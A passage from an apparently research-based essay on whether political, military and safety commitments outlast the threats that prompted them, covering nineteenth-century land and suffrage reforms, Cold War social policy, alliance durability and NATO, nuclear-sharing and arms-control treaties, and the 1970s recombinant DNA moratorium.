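The model's more important limitation here is its assumption that the elite can never take the vote back. It can therefore explain why people demand power but not whether they will keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by pointing out that people become harder to exclude once they have formed parties, which is a kind of exit cost. But that cost is not always high enough to prevent exclusion. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. In 1850, the legislature took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup.

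### Prussia after Napoleon

Prussia made two kinds of concession under pressure from France. Napoleon destroyed its army in October 1806, and Prussia lost about half its territory in the 1807 peace treaty. The king's reforming ministers concluded that people who had no stake in the state would not fight for it. In October 1807, an edict began to abolish serfdom. Peasants would be free to leave their village, marry and choose an occupation without their lord's permission, and by November 1810 nobody in Prussia would be a serf.

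The edict did not give the peasants their farms, and they still owed labour and dues for them. In 1811, the government offered them full ownership in return for giving the lord a third or a half of the land, depending on how secure their rights to it had been.

The political promise came later, after Napoleon escaped from Elba in early 1815. On 22 May, with another campaign about to begin, King Frederick William III promised a written constitution and a body to represent the people. A commission was to start work on 1 September. The allies defeated Napoleon at Waterloo on 18 June, and no commission had started work by the end of September. In 1823, the king established advisory provincial assemblies dominated by landowners. He died in 1840 without having created a national parliament.

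Napoleon's defeat made it safe to break the promise, but it doesn't fully explain why the king did so. His chancellor, Hardenberg, kept working for a constitution for several years after Waterloo. Conservative nobles and the Austrian minister Metternich opposed him. In 1819 a student murdered the playwright August von Kotzebue. The murder helped persuade the king that the danger now came from radicals at home, which made a parliament look like part of the threat.

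One part of the promise did bind his successor. In 1820, to reassure creditors, the king had decreed that Prussia would take on no new state loans without the consent of the future national assembly. By 1847 his son, Frederick William IV, wanted to borrow for a railway to East Prussia, and he called the provincial assemblies together in Berlin to approve the loan. They refused, partly because he would not agree to call them regularly. Prussia got its constitution only after the revolution of 1848, and the king soon replaced equal voting with a system that gave the richest taxpayers far more weight.

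Serfdom remained abolished, but on terms that suited the lords. A declaration of 1816 restricted the ownership scheme to larger, long-established farms. Peasants with smaller holdings had to wait until 1850 for a general right to buy out their obligations, and many had lost their land by then.

### Austria after 1848

Austria conceded both kinds of reform within a few months. An uprising in Vienna in March 1848 forced the emperor to promise a constitution, and an elected parliament met in July. One of its members, a farmer's son named Hans Kudlich, proposed freeing the peasants from their lords. A law of 7 September ended compulsory labour and the lords' authority over their tenants.

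In October, the army recaptured Vienna from a second uprising. Kudlich tried to rally the countryside to defend the city, but most peasants already had what they wanted and stayed at home. The new emperor, Franz Joseph, dissolved the parliament in March 1849 and issued his own constitution, which he never fully put into effect. He revoked it on the last day of 1851, but the decrees he issued that day confirmed that the peasants would remain free.

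### Why the land reforms lasted

A ruler can break a promise of a parliament by doing nothing. But to restore serfdom, Franz Joseph would have had to send soldiers into thousands of villages to force people back to work for their lords, which might have revived the threat of revolution. A freed peasant also gains from his land every year without the ruler's help, but the vote is worth something only if the government keeps holding elections and respects their results. This helps explain why the French could lose the vote within two years of getting it.

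The lords who lost from the land reforms had also received compensation. Prussian lords gained land. In most of the Austrian lands, officials valued the lords' lost dues and wrote off a third. Peasants paid another third, public funds covered the rest, and the lords received interest-bearing bonds. Reversing the reform would have meant undoing this settlement as well.

Finally, the monarchs had reasons to keep the peasants free. Free peasants paid taxes to the state and served in its army directly, rather than through a lord. A parliament, by contrast, would have taken power from the monarchs.

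Reforms that grant property can be reversed, as can those that grant political rights. The Prussian peasants who lost out in 1816 had a claim to property, but most had not yet received it. The Bolsheviks let Russian peasants divide up the great estates in 1917, when they badly needed peasant support, but forced them into collective farms from 1929. Completed transfers of land are hard to reverse, but a government with enough force and determination can still do it.

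South Korea and Taiwan later followed the Austrian pattern of giving people land but not political power. Both redistributed farmland around 1950, when their rulers feared that communism would spread from their neighbours. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land and Taiwan about a quarter. Both countries remained fairly equal, but neither became a lasting democracy until decades later.

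### Social policy after the Bolshevik Revolution

By the early twentieth century, many European workers could vote, and the main concessions elites had left to offer them were money, shorter hours and insurance. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue that the Russian Revolution of 1917 made elites elsewhere more willing to offer these concessions, because it showed that a workers' revolution could succeed. They also stress the role of the Communist International (Comintern), which Lenin's government founded in Moscow in March 1919 to spread the revolution.

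As part of their evidence, they use Norwegian archives and other sources for 1915 to 1924 to trace changes in how elites perceived the threat and what they conceded. Norway is a good case because its Labour Party belonged to the Comintern from 1919 to 1923, and its parliament legislated an eight-hour working day in 1919. But evidence from one country cannot show what would have happened without the threat, and governments that had much less to fear from revolution also shortened the working day around this time.

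Rasmussen and Knutsen therefore compare countries as well. One of their measures of the threat is whether a country had representatives at the Comintern's 1919 meeting, because they reason that a labour movement with ties to Moscow made revolution at home more believable. States facing a greater threat by these measures expanded a range of social policies more than other states did. The Comintern measure is crude, because war and blockade kept many foreign delegates away and some who attended already lived in Russia. But errors of this kind would usually obscure a real relationship rather than create a false one.

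Some of the differences between countries lasted for decades after the revolutionary wave of 1917 to 1923. Rasmussen and Knutsen link these lasting effects to the communist parties that formed after the Comintern was founded. Where such a party remained strong, the elite still had something to fear, so the policies may have lasted partly because the threat did, in a milder and more permanent form. This would make those countries more like Acemoglu and Robinson's Germany, where the elite had to keep making concessions because the threat kept returning. The lasting differences therefore don't necessarily show that social policies outlive the fear that produced them.

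### The Cold War and the welfare state

After 1945, the threat was larger and lasted longer. Communist governments offered guaranteed employment and free healthcare, and Western governments had to persuade their workers that capitalism could do as well for them. In Denmark, for example, the Social Democrats were competing with communists for votes and union members when parliament made the state pension universal in 1956.

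Obinger and Schmitt (2011), in *Guns and Butter?*, tested whether this rivalry raised social spending. They examined 16 Western European countries and five communist ones between 1961 and 1989 and found that spending in one bloc rose after it had risen in the other, even when they accounted for economic growth, the number of elderly people and several other influences.

The result is weaker for the West alone, where Obinger and Schmitt found no clear effect over the whole period. When they separated the decades, they found a strong effect in the 1970s but a negative one in the 1960s. The response was no stronger in countries near the Iron Curtain or in those with strong communist parties, although both groups should have felt the threat most. Social spending as a share of national income peaked in the early 1980s and then fell slightly, several years before the communist governments collapsed.

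Sant'Anna and Weller (2019), in *The Threat of Communism during Cold War*, looked at inequality instead. They listed 41 events connected with the spread of communism, such as the Cuban Revolution, and gave each more weight the closer it was to a country's capital. They compared this measure with the richest 1%'s share of income in 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1990. They left out the United States because its government had influenced many of the events.

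The top 1% received a smaller share of national income after communist events nearby, but the effect was small. Their average share was about 8%, and the suppression of the 1953 uprising in East Berlin lowered it by an estimated 0.19 percentage points in Denmark and 0.08 in France. The list of events also has a weakness. Soviet troops fired on workers in East Berlin, which probably made communism less attractive to workers in Copenhagen. If Danish employers became more generous afterwards, fear of a Soviet invasion may have mattered more than fear of a revolution at home.

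Fear of communism could also hurt workers. Jacobin's *The Cold War Made It Harder for the Left to Win* (2022) argues that this fear set back social democratic reform on the whole. In the United States, union laws from the early Cold War weakened organised labour, and in occupied Japan the authorities kept communists out of the unions. A threat gives leverage to groups that rulers want to win over, but rulers may suppress groups they associate with the enemy.

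### After the Soviet collapse

If fear of communism restrained inequality, then inequality should have grown once the fear was gone. It did grow in most rich countries, but the timing makes the cause hard to identify. The rise began around 1980 in several of them, about a decade before the Soviet Union fell. Sant'Anna and Weller list only two events after 1979, so by their measure the threat had already faded by then. But in those years governments also cut top tax rates and opened their markets, new technology raised the pay of skilled workers, and unions began to lose members. British union membership peaked in 1979.

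Sant'Anna and Weller tried to separate some of these influences by controlling for trade, union membership and top tax rates. Their result for 1950 to 1990 held, although the estimate became somewhat smaller in some versions. When they extended the data to 2005, the estimate became two to three times as large, as one would expect if the end of communism had removed a restraint on top incomes. But the list contains no events after 1989, so anything else that raised inequality in the most exposed countries during the 1990s could also have increased the estimate. Finland and Sweden, for example, were both close to the Soviet Union and had severe banking crises early in that decade.

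This explanation also fits poorly with geography, because the share of the top 1% grew especially fast in the United States and Britain, which were much further from the Iron Curtain than West Germany or Austria. The Soviet threat ended for all of them at the same time, so its disappearance cannot explain why their paths differed so much. National choices about taxes, wages and unions probably explain more of that difference.

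These explanations partly overlap. Sant'Anna and Weller found that strong unions were associated with lower top incomes mainly when communist events occurred nearby, which suggests that unions bargained better when employers were afraid. The end of communism also opened Eastern Europe to Western investment, giving companies a new source of cheaper labour. Some of the effects people attribute to globalisation or weaker unions may therefore be indirect results of the fading threat.

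Social spending followed a different course from top incomes. Obinger and Schmitt mention the prediction that welfare states would become more vulnerable without a communist rival, but they could not test it because their data stop in 1989. Since then, many governments have tightened unemployment benefits and raised pension ages, though Denmark still has its universal pension. Rich democracies on average now spend a larger share of national income on social programmes than when the Berlin Wall fell, partly because their populations are older.

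Pensions resemble the Austrian land reform in some respects. Millions of voters receive them or have paid towards them for decades, and a government that abolished them would be taking away something people already count on. Low inequality had no such protection, because it depended on wage bargains and tax rates that employers and governments renegotiated every few years. Once they had less to fear, they could settle on different terms.

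## Alliances and nuclear sharing after a common enemy is gone

Military alliances offer a more direct test of whether a commitment outlasts its threat than Cold War wage increases do. Employers seldom said they were raising wages out of fear of communism, whereas allies sign a dated promise to help one another in war, usually with a particular enemy in mind. Historians can often say when that enemy lost or collapsed.

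Realists, who explain the behaviour of states mainly by power and the need for security, expect alliances to end once the shared threat recedes. Kenneth Waltz argued that states form alliances to balance the power of a stronger state. Stephen Walt added that states balance against threats rather than power alone, so it also matters how close the other state is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. Duffield (2012) points out in *Alliances* that each of these theories of why alliances form also implies a theory of why they end. Members of an alliance give up some of their freedom, and they have little reason to keep doing so once there is nobody to balance. In Walt's theory, an alliance could dissolve even if the enemy remained just as strong, provided it came to seem friendlier.

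When the Cold War ended, Waltz and John Mearsheimer applied this reasoning to NATO. They expected it to eventually fall apart or become ineffective, even if it survived on paper. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, doubted that the Germans would put up with NATO if its purpose was to restrain them, though some people hoped it would last for that reason. Walt (1997), in *Why alliances endure or collapse*, took a more flexible view. He thought that alliances often collapse when perceptions of threat change, but also when members find other ways to protect themselves or begin to doubt their partners. He also thought that strong leaders can sometimes hold an alliance together despite these strains.

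### How often alliances end with their threat

The historical record seems at first to support the realists. In *Alliance History and the Future NATO*, Warren (2010) counted 63 major military alliances over the previous 500 years, of which 47 had disbanded. Forty of those 47 had collective defence among their core purposes, and two-thirds of these defence pacts ended because the threat had been eliminated or had defeated the alliance. Warren, a colonel in the US Army, concluded that NATO's role as a defence pact would probably end too, though he thought the alliance could still be useful for other joint operations.

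The words in brackets undermine the two-thirds figure. An alliance that ends because its enemy has disappeared supports the realist prediction, but one that ends because the enemy has conquered its members does not, since the threat was then at its greatest. Germany, for example, still threatened both members of the British-Polish alliance when it conquered Poland in 1939. Two-thirds of 40 is about 27 alliances. If, for illustration, nine of those had lost to their enemy, only 18 of the 40, less than half, would have ended because the threat was gone.

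Even an accurate count of those 18 would not show how much losing its enemy endangers an alliance, because it includes only alliances that ended. We would also need to know how many lost their enemy and continued. Most alliances are short-lived anyway. Duffield calculates that about 263 defensive alliances that existed between 1815 and 2003 lasted 13.4 years on average, so many would have ended within a few years of almost any event.

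Wars make it harder to determine why an alliance ended, because they remove threats, destroy states and rearrange power at once. Of about 40 alliances formed before 1870, only two outlived the wars of German unification, and only two of those that existed before the First World War outlived it. An alliance that disappeared in 1918 might have lost its enemy, its members or its usefulness to a new government, and the date alone is not enough to determine which.

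### Which changes end alliances early

Separating these causes requires following alliances year by year, as *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) does for 304 two-state alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 105 ended when a member broke the terms or pulled out early, and 75 ended when both members replaced the alliance with one that had different obligations. Another 47 ran to their agreed end, 33 ended because a member lost its independence to an outsider, and the remaining 44 were still running or had been renewed on the same terms.

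Leeds and Savun measured the threat to each alliance member by adding up the share of world power held by its potential enemies. These were neighbours and major powers that were not its allies and whose foreign policy was not similar to its own, judged mainly by their pattern of alliances. If the total had fallen by more than 30% for either member since the alliance began, they counted the threat as reduced. For example, if a country's potential enemies held 20% of world power when it signed, the threat would count as reduced once they held less than 14%.

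A reduced threat raised the risk that members would end or renegotiate the alliance early by 62%. If 5% of comparable alliances would normally end this way in a given year, about 8% would do so after the threat had fallen. This supports the realists only weakly. Leeds and Savun tried thresholds between 10% and 50% for a reduced threat, and the effect was always in the same direction but statistically significant only at the 30% threshold. It was also not significant for broken alliances when they were separated from renegotiated ones.

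Other changes mattered at least as reliably. The risk rose by 88% when either member's share of world power had changed by more than a tenth in either direction, and by 53% when either had changed its political institutions noticeably, such as by becoming more democratic. It more than tripled in a year when a member formed a new alliance with an outsider, although Leeds and Savun warn that some states look for new partners because they already want to leave the old alliance. The summary of the study, published a year later as *Terminating Alliances*, gave power shifts, domestic change and new alliances as examples of what leads states to break their promises, and did not mention falling threat.

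Leeds and Savun probably understate the effect of a vanished threat, because they count an alliance whose treaty runs out as one that fulfilled its purpose. Members who see that their enemy is gone may wait for the treaty to expire, so the results cover governments that could not wait.

The results also suggest what holds an alliance together. Members were 62% less likely to break an alliance that included cooperation on other matters, such as trade, and 59% less likely to break one between a major and a minor power. Alliances with democratic members were also less likely to end because a member broke them. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* found that, in alliances between 1919 and 2001, non-democracies became more likely to leave early when a different coalition of social groups came to support the government, but democracies did not.

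Surprisingly, formal ratification made no significant difference to whether states broke an alliance, and alliances that required military coordination in peacetime were about twice as likely to end in violation. Leeds and Savun had expected coordination to make violation less likely, because states would want to protect what they had invested in joint bases and commands. They suggest that some ambitious agreements collapse over the details before they really start, as a planned union of Syria and Libya did soon after 1980. States may also demand more coordination from partners they already distrust, in which case the distrust would explain the violations.

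### What NATO could put to new use

NATO has coordinated its members' armies in peacetime more closely than almost any other alliance, and it has lasted since 1949. In *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, Wallander (2000) tried to explain how it survived the 1990s. Earlier scholars had argued that institutions survive because maintaining one takes fewer resources than building another. She accepted this but thought it explained too little, because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, had also taken a great deal of resources to build, and its members abandoned it.

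Wallander's answer borrows from the economics of firms. A machine that makes parts for a single customer is worth little if that customer leaves, while a lorry can deliver goods to anybody. She applied this distinction to an alliance's assets, by which she meant its rules, procedures and habits as well as its equipment. The American naval bases in the western Pacific, for example, were useful after the Cold War only if a new danger arose nearby, whereas an aircraft carrier could sail to wherever the danger was.

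NATO's plans for nuclear escalation and the large armies it kept near the East German border were useful for countering the Soviet Union and little else. But NATO also had a council where the allies made decisions, a permanent military headquarters with officers from many countries, and common standards for equipment. These were general assets, because any joint military operation needs them.

A third group of assets had little to do with the Soviet Union. The allies needed West German soldiers but feared a German army, so when West Germany joined in 1955, it agreed not to create a general staff, and its forces came under NATO's commander. Multinational commands and civilian control of the military also helped reassure members about one another. Wallander argued that an alliance with such assets could survive the loss of its enemy if mistrust and instability remained.

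She set out in advance what evidence would support this account and what would contradict it.

| What should happen if the account is right | What would count against it | What Wallander found by 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO gives up assets specific to the Soviet threat | NATO survives by using those assets for new problems | US troops in Europe fell from 325,000 to 100,000, and NATO cut its deployed short-range nuclear forces by 80% |
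| Members turn general assets to new problems | Members cannot make them work for new problems | The military command ran peacekeeping in Bosnia, after a slow start |
| New arrangements grow out of the old ones for managing mistrust | New arrangements have other origins | Former enemies joined NATO's exercises and adopted its standards for civilian control |

Officials told Wallander that for the first few years after the Cold War, NATO lasted mainly through inertia, American leadership and a general feeling that it must not disappear. When war broke out in Bosnia in 1992, the alliance had planned and practiced only for defending its own territory, and its members were reluctant to get involved. By late 1995, however, they could send a peacekeeping force using procedures they already had. They gave each country its own sector, as they had in West Germany, to limit friction between the armies.

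Many of the assets that helped were mundane. The NATO secretary-general's office could send members a proposal and treat it as approved unless one of them objected, and over the years governments had become reluctant to be the one that objected. NATO also had technical standards to ensure, for example, that fuel hoses and nozzles fit. When it began joint exercises with former Warsaw Pact countries in the 1990s, its commanders had to share these standards, which they had kept secret from those countries for forty years.

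### How far the account can be trusted

Most of the evidence fits Wallander's predictions, but deciding which assets are specific to a threat is partly a matter of judgement. NATO created its integrated command after North Korea invaded the South in 1950, because its members feared a Soviet attack. If the command had failed in Bosnia, a critic could have called it an asset specific to the Soviet threat. Her interviews don't settle the matter, because fifteen of the sixteen were with American officials who had worked on NATO's adaptation and might be expected to think it had gone fairly well.

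NATO kept at least one commitment specific to an outside enemy, Article 5 of its treaty, which promises to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. Some officials told Wallander that Article 5 had little effect on daily work in the 1990s. But Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic badly wanted it, and they gained it when they moved from joint exercises to full membership in 1999.

It's harder to say how Wallander's account fits with Leeds and Savun's finding that military coordination made violation more likely. Their sample contains only alliances between two states, so it excludes NATO. They also measured the coordination promised in the original agreement. By that standard NATO would have scored low, because its 1949 treaty provided for little more than a council and a defence committee. Perhaps coordination that allies build gradually, once they have found they can work together,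 strengthens an alliance more than coordination they promise at the start, but no one has shown this with the data described here.

American power is the obvious rival explanation for NATO's survival. Wallander replies that Europe's own institutions also grew in the 1990s without depending on the United States, and that Washington could not have acted as it did in Bosnia without NATO's headquarters. Duffield gives roughly equal weight to NATO's assets and the new dangers they helped members meet, and thinks neither alone would have been enough to justify the alliance. He finds little evidence that NATO's staff saved it by lobbying for their own jobs, since the main decisions matched what member governments already wanted.

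### The Warsaw Pact

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, months before the Soviet Union did. In February, its members agreed to close its military structures by the end of March, and on 1 July they ended the political alliance. The Soviet government had hoped to keep a reformed version, but Rafferty (2000) reports in *Alliances as Institutions* that its allies threatened to leave one by one, which would have been more humiliating than a joint dissolution.

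The Warsaw Pact had many institutions and still dissolved, so having institutions is not enough to preserve an alliance. Rafferty argues that the Soviet Union designed the Pact's institutions to serve its own interests. Officers trained in Moscow led the Eastern European armies, which never exercised as an integrated force except with Soviet troops. Moscow played its allies off against one another because it feared they might unite against it, and in 1968 it led several of them in an invasion of Czechoslovakia, another member. In Wallander's terms, the Pact had few assets that could help its members trust one another.

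The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 even though its official enemy, NATO, still existed. The Soviet Union was no longer willing to hold its allies by force. For many Poles and Czechs, the Soviet army had always been the greater danger, and leaving the alliance was a way to escape it. The Pact is therefore better evidence about commitments that rest on coercion than about what happens when a shared threat recedes. This makes it a poor match for NATO, although people often compare the two as alliances that both lost their enemy, with only the better-designed one surviving.

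An alliance can also break down while its enemy remains strong. In the mid-1980s, with the Cold War still under way, New Zealand refused to admit American warships that might be carrying nuclear weapons, and in 1986 the United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty, which also included Australia. Rafferty notes that the three countries had built few joint institutions, which helped them avoid arguments about their different aims but left little to hold them together when a serious dispute arose.

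### A threat that came back

NATO's survival would be stronger evidence that alliances outlast a shared threat if the threat from Russia had not returned. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, ending long traditions of staying out of military alliances. Realists would also predict that NATO would last once the threat returned, so Wallander's theory isn't needed to explain its survival since then.

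This leaves 1991 to 2014 as the real test, though even then the threat had not entirely gone. Duffield's first explanation for NATO's survival is that Russia still had the strongest military on the continent and nobody could be sure of its intentions. Wallander also mentions that American officials were unwilling to accept even a small risk of a new Russian threat. The allies may have kept NATO partly as insurance. If so, its survival still depended on a danger, one they judged likely enough to return.

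NATO members' promise to defend one another stayed in the treaty after the Cold War, but their military means to keep it shrank. In 1990, NATO kept 70% to 90% of its forces ready to act within two days. By 1999, it kept only 35% to 60% of a smaller force ready within 30 days. That was a sensible response to the Soviet collapse, but European governments kept cutting for years afterwards. In 2014, only three of the 28 members were spending 2% of national income on defence, the level they had set as a guideline.

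### Britain, America and the atomic bomb

Alliances usually have several purposes, so it's hard to know which one keeps the members together. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States also made a much narrower commitment, to share their work on the atomic bomb.

British scientists had helped convince the Americans that a bomb was feasible, but by early 1943 the American project was far larger and its managers were restricting what they told the British. Winston Churchill complained to President Franklin Roosevelt, and in August 1943 the two men signed the Quebec Agreement. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. A joint committee in Washington would oversee the exchange. Britain let the president decide its share of any postwar industrial benefits. Dozens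 of British scientists then moved to North America to work on the project.

The agreement did not clearly say what would happen to the exchange in peacetime. In September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt addressed this in a short note, or aide-mémoire, which they signed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. It said that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes "should continue after the defeat of Japan unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

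Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Japan surrendered in August. In November, President Harry Truman signed a new statement with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada in favour of "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. But when Britain asked for help building its own atomic plant, he refused, telling the British in April 1946 that the statement did not require it. That August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, which made it a crime to give secret atomic information to any other country, including Britain. The collaboration had effectively ended less than a year after Japan's surrender.

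Secrecy is one explanation. Roosevelt had told almost none of his advisers about the Hyde Park note. When British officials raised it in the summer of 1945, the Americans could not find their copy and asked for a photograph of the British one. The American copy turned up years later in the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because a clerk had misunderstood "tube alloys", the British code name for the project. Congress was not told about the Quebec Agreement either, and leading members learned of it only in 1947. According to Churchill, McMahon later said the act would not have passed if senators had known about the agreement.

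Churchill had reason to stress Congress's ignorance, because it put the blame on Clement Attlee, his successor and political rival, for keeping quiet. But Truman turned down the British request more than three months before the act became law, and by then his officials had seen the Hyde Park note. Ignorance can explain why Congress made no exception for Britain, but not why Truman had already refused to help. The senators who learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947 didn't feel bound by it either. They were angry that it gave Britain a veto over the American use of the bomb, and they wanted to remove that veto.

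Secrecy made the promise easy to break. A government that abandons a public treaty has to explain itself to voters, courts and other allies, but in 1946 very few people knew there was anything to explain. Publishing the note might have helped, but making it a formal treaty might not have, since Leeds and Savun found no significant difference in how often states violated ratified alliances and less formal ones.

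The Soviet Union was already emerging as the next common enemy when the collaboration ended, but fear of it made sharing with Britain look more dangerous. In September 1945, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa defected with evidence of a spy ring. In March 1946, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviets while working in Canada. The news came while the Senate was drafting the act and encouraged senators to tighten the rules.

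Britain also had less to offer by then. The United States had already built and used the bomb, and could continue without British scientists. But it needed uranium, and Britain had a claim on much of the supply from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948, the two countries made an agreement known as the modus vivendi. Britain gave up its veto over the use of the bomb and let the United States have the Congo's ore for two years. In return, the United States offered information in nine areas, which did not include making weapons.

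The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, gave the United States and Britain a reason to cooperate more closely, and they discussed combining their nuclear programmes. In early 1950, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union throughout his time with the British team at Los Alamos. The talks soon collapsed. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957.

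A month before that last test, the Soviet Union had put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, which suggested that it would soon have missiles able to reach American cities. President Dwight Eisenhower, who had disliked the McMahon Act for years, persuaded Congress to amend it. The amended act allowed the government to share weapon designs with an ally only if the ally had already made substantial progress on its own, a condition only Britain could meet. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958, and it is still in force.

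Nuclear sharing between the United States and Britain broadly fits the realist prediction, since it stopped after one enemy surrendered and resumed against another. But the gap lasted twelve years, and for most of that time both governments considered the Soviet Union a serious danger. This common threat did not revive sharing until the Americans thought they would gain more from British knowledge than they would lose through British leaks. The 1958 agreement has also outlived the Soviet Union. By 1991, Britain's submarines carried American-made missiles, so ending the exchange would have been extremely expensive for Britain, and the two countries' laboratories had worked together for a generation.

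### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union had no common outside enemy, but they shared the danger of nuclear war. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, they agreed to strict limits on defences against long-range missiles. The idea was that if either side built such defences, the other would build more missiles to overcome them, and in a crisis each might be tempted to strike first. A 1974 amendment limited each side to one site with no more than 100 interceptors, and neither was allowed to defend its whole territory.

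The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. He argued that the treaty belonged to another era because the Soviet Union and its hostility with the United States no longer existed. He also said the country needed to defend itself against missiles from hostile smaller states and from terrorists.

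A receding threat was one of the United States' official reasons for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but not the only one. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and Congress had voted the next year to build a national missile defence as soon as it was technically possible. Many Republicans had opposed the treaty even when the Soviet threat was at its height. Better relations with Russia probably did more to make withdrawal less risky than to motivate it. Withdrawing in 1983 might have set off a crisis, whereas in 2001 President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

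That calm did not last. In 2018, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. Russia might have built them anyway. By then the United States had installed only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the treaty would have allowed at a single site. American officials had been right that the danger from Russia was low in 2001, but the treaty was also meant to guard against that danger returning, and it was no longer in force to restrain either side when relations soured.

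### An agreement that ended as danger grew

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, is a clear counterexample to the idea, which these cases might suggest, that agreements last only while the danger does. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. It was to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in 2021.

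Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, although Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025, he offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, when both governments had more reason to fear nuclear war than when they signed it.

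The two chemical firms in the earlier model would find their promise easier to keep as the danger rose, because neither wanted an accidental explosion. For nuclear rivals, much of the danger comes from the other side. Greater hostility makes limits more valuable, but it also makes cheating more frightening, inspectors less welcome and concessions harder to defend at home. The United States and China face a similar difficulty in their talks about AI, since each fears the other as well as the technology.

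START I, New START's predecessor, expired in December 2009, when relations were improving, and the two presidents signed a replacement four months later. Relations were hostile when New START ended, but China's arsenal had also grown, from roughly 240 nuclear warheads in 2010 to about 600 by 2025, and American officials had become less willing to accept limits that did not apply to China. Still, the war in Ukraine very likely had an effect, since Russia gave it as the reason for suspending the treaty. The fixed end date also made a difference, because New START could expire without either government having to act, whereas an American president had to announce and defend a withdrawal to end the ABM Treaty.

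## Safety promises by scientists and industries after a scare

Unlike nuclear rivals, scientists and companies that adopt safety rules after a scare can reduce the danger without an enemy's consent, because the hazard comes from their own work. But they also pay for the precautions, and they usually write the rules and judge whether they have kept them, as AI developers do with their safety frameworks.

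Between 1974 and 1989, molecular biologists, the owners of American nuclear power stations and American chemical companies each made safety commitments after a scare. The biologists later relaxed their rules, the nuclear industry has kept most of its rules, and the chemical companies' promise seems to have had little effect on their pollution.

### Biologists halt their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give the bacteria DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

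In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The halt was meant from the start to last only "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards". According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had not tried to police themselves like this since 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data.

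Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the halt. Complying required fairly little sacrifice because few laboratories could yet do the experiments, related work could continue, and the halt lasted only about seven months.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed careful practices, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. For riskier work, researchers also had to use bacteria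 too weak to live outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned some experiments. Laboratories that broke the rules could lose their NIH funding, but the guidelines did not bind private companies.

The rules became harder to keep once there was more to gain by breaking them. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and started again.

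### Why the estimated risk fell

To cause an epidemic, a laboratory bacterium would have to escape, then either survive or pass its new DNA to a hardier strain. The DNA would then have to produce something harmful inside a microbe that could spread from person to person. In 1974 nobody had good estimates of how likely any of these steps was. Over the next five years, biologists found reasons to think several were very unlikely.

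K-12, the usual laboratory strain of E. coli, had been grown in laboratories since the 1920s. When British researchers swallowed large doses of it, it generally disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. A gut bacterium needs many traits to cause disease, such as the ability to cling to the gut wall, and K-12 had not become dangerous when researchers gave it some of them.

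Also in 1977, two teams discovered that the genes of animals and their viruses often contain interruptions, which a cell must edit out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a random piece of animal DNA was much less likely to work inside them than people had assumed. This argument did not apply to genes that researchers had prepared to work in bacteria, and inserting such genes soon became the main commercial use of the technique.

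Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH ran the most direct test by trying to make the feared accident happen. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, and put its DNA into K-12 in a maximum-containment laboratory. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect mice that ate them or were injected with them. Some constructs with two copies joined end to end did cause infections when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself.

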